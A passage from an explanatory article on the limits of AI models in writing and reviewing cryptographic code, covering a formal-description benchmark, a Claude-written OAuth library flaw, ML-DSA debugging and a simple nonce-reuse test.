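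A model that writes the description can make this kind of omission. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CrypFormBench*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on schemes that experts had already classified as safe or unsafe. One task was to turn a plain-language account of a scheme into a formal description, in seven languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. The tools could analyse about 15% of its descriptions, and about 62% of those led to the right verdict, so roughly one attempt in 11 produced a correct result. The tools could analyse only 5% of GPT-4o's descriptions, but all of those led to the right verdict.

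The dangerous descriptions are those that run but give the wrong verdict, since one that doesn't run misleads nobody. More than a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions that ran gave the wrong verdict. That figure includes secure schemes judged insecure as well as insecure schemes judged secure, so it doesn't show how often insecure schemes passed as safe. Li and colleagues warn that a small omission, such as a missing security claim, can produce a misleading result. They also found that models repaired descriptions with reported errors much more easily than descriptions that ran but gave the wrong verdict. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

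Formal analysis would usually miss the clinic's fault. Many descriptions assume that only the key can decrypt the data and leave out the nonce, so the analysis can't detect a repeated one. More detailed methods include the nonce, and a proof would fail if the description set it to zeros. But if someone describes the program as "encrypts each record with AES-GCM", the description omits the zeros and the tool can't detect the fault.

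### Cloudflare's login library

An expert can notice problems that nobody wrote down. A cryptographic engineer would probably check the clinic's constant and also ask where the key is stored and who can copy the database. But expert review is expensive, and experts overlook things.

In 2025 Cloudflare published a library for OAuth, the access system that developers used in the Gmail experiment. According to the project's notes, Claude wrote most of the code and Cloudflare's engineers reviewed it thoroughly against the relevant standards. The library still had a serious flaw, which Cloudflare fixed and disclosed as CVE-2025-4143.

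In OAuth, the server finishes a login by sending a temporary code to the app's return address. Each app registers its permitted addresses in advance, and the server must refuse any other, or an attacker could have the code sent to their own website. The library checked the address when the app exchanged the code for access, but not at the start, where the check matters more. According to the disclosure, the developer knew the requirement well and had thought about it while designing the library, but did not make sure that the library implemented it.

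The reviewers had to notice that a line was missing, which is harder than spotting a bad one. Human programmers have made the same mistake many times, so the flaw is not evidence that Claude writes worse code than people do. A test could have caught the flaw by asking the server to use an unregistered address and checking that it refused. Because the standard states the rule, a reviewer could write a test for each such requirement instead of relying on memory. The published rule also made the flaw easy to confirm once somebody had pointed it out.

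### Valsorda's signature code

In 2025 Valsorda, the engineer who later drew the more alarming conclusion from the NSA's list, was implementing ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard. His code rejected every valid signature. He asked Claude Code why, and it found the cause within minutes.

ML-DSA keeps only the leading part of certain numbers. Valsorda's verification code did this twice, which is like shortening 4,872 to its thousands digit, 4, and then taking the thousands digit of 4, which is 0. He had combined two steps in one function for signing, then reused that function for verification, where the first step had already been done. He discarded Claude's fix and reorganized the code himself. He also gave Claude two bugs he had already solved in the same project, and it found both.

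Valsorda did not have to trust Claude, because he used it only to find where to look. His tests failed before the repair and passed after it, he could follow the explanation, and he already knew the answer for the two older bugs. A wrong suggestion would have wasted a few minutes of his time. Three bugs are a small sample, and all of them made the program fail visibly. The clinic's fault causes no visible failure, so its developer would have had no failing test to show Claude.

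He could ask a reviewing model to provide one. If a second model says that the nonce repeats, it should be able to write a test that fails because of it:

```python
first = encrypt(record)
second = encrypt(record)
assert first != second
```

This is the earlier test, which encrypts one record twice. It fails on the clinic's program and passes after the repair. The developer can run these three lines without knowing about nonces, and a false alarm, such as the one about Java's key generator, would be much harder to support with a failing test. But the test catches only this form of the fault, and it exists only if a reviewer raises the alarm, so the developer has no test to run if the second model approves the code.
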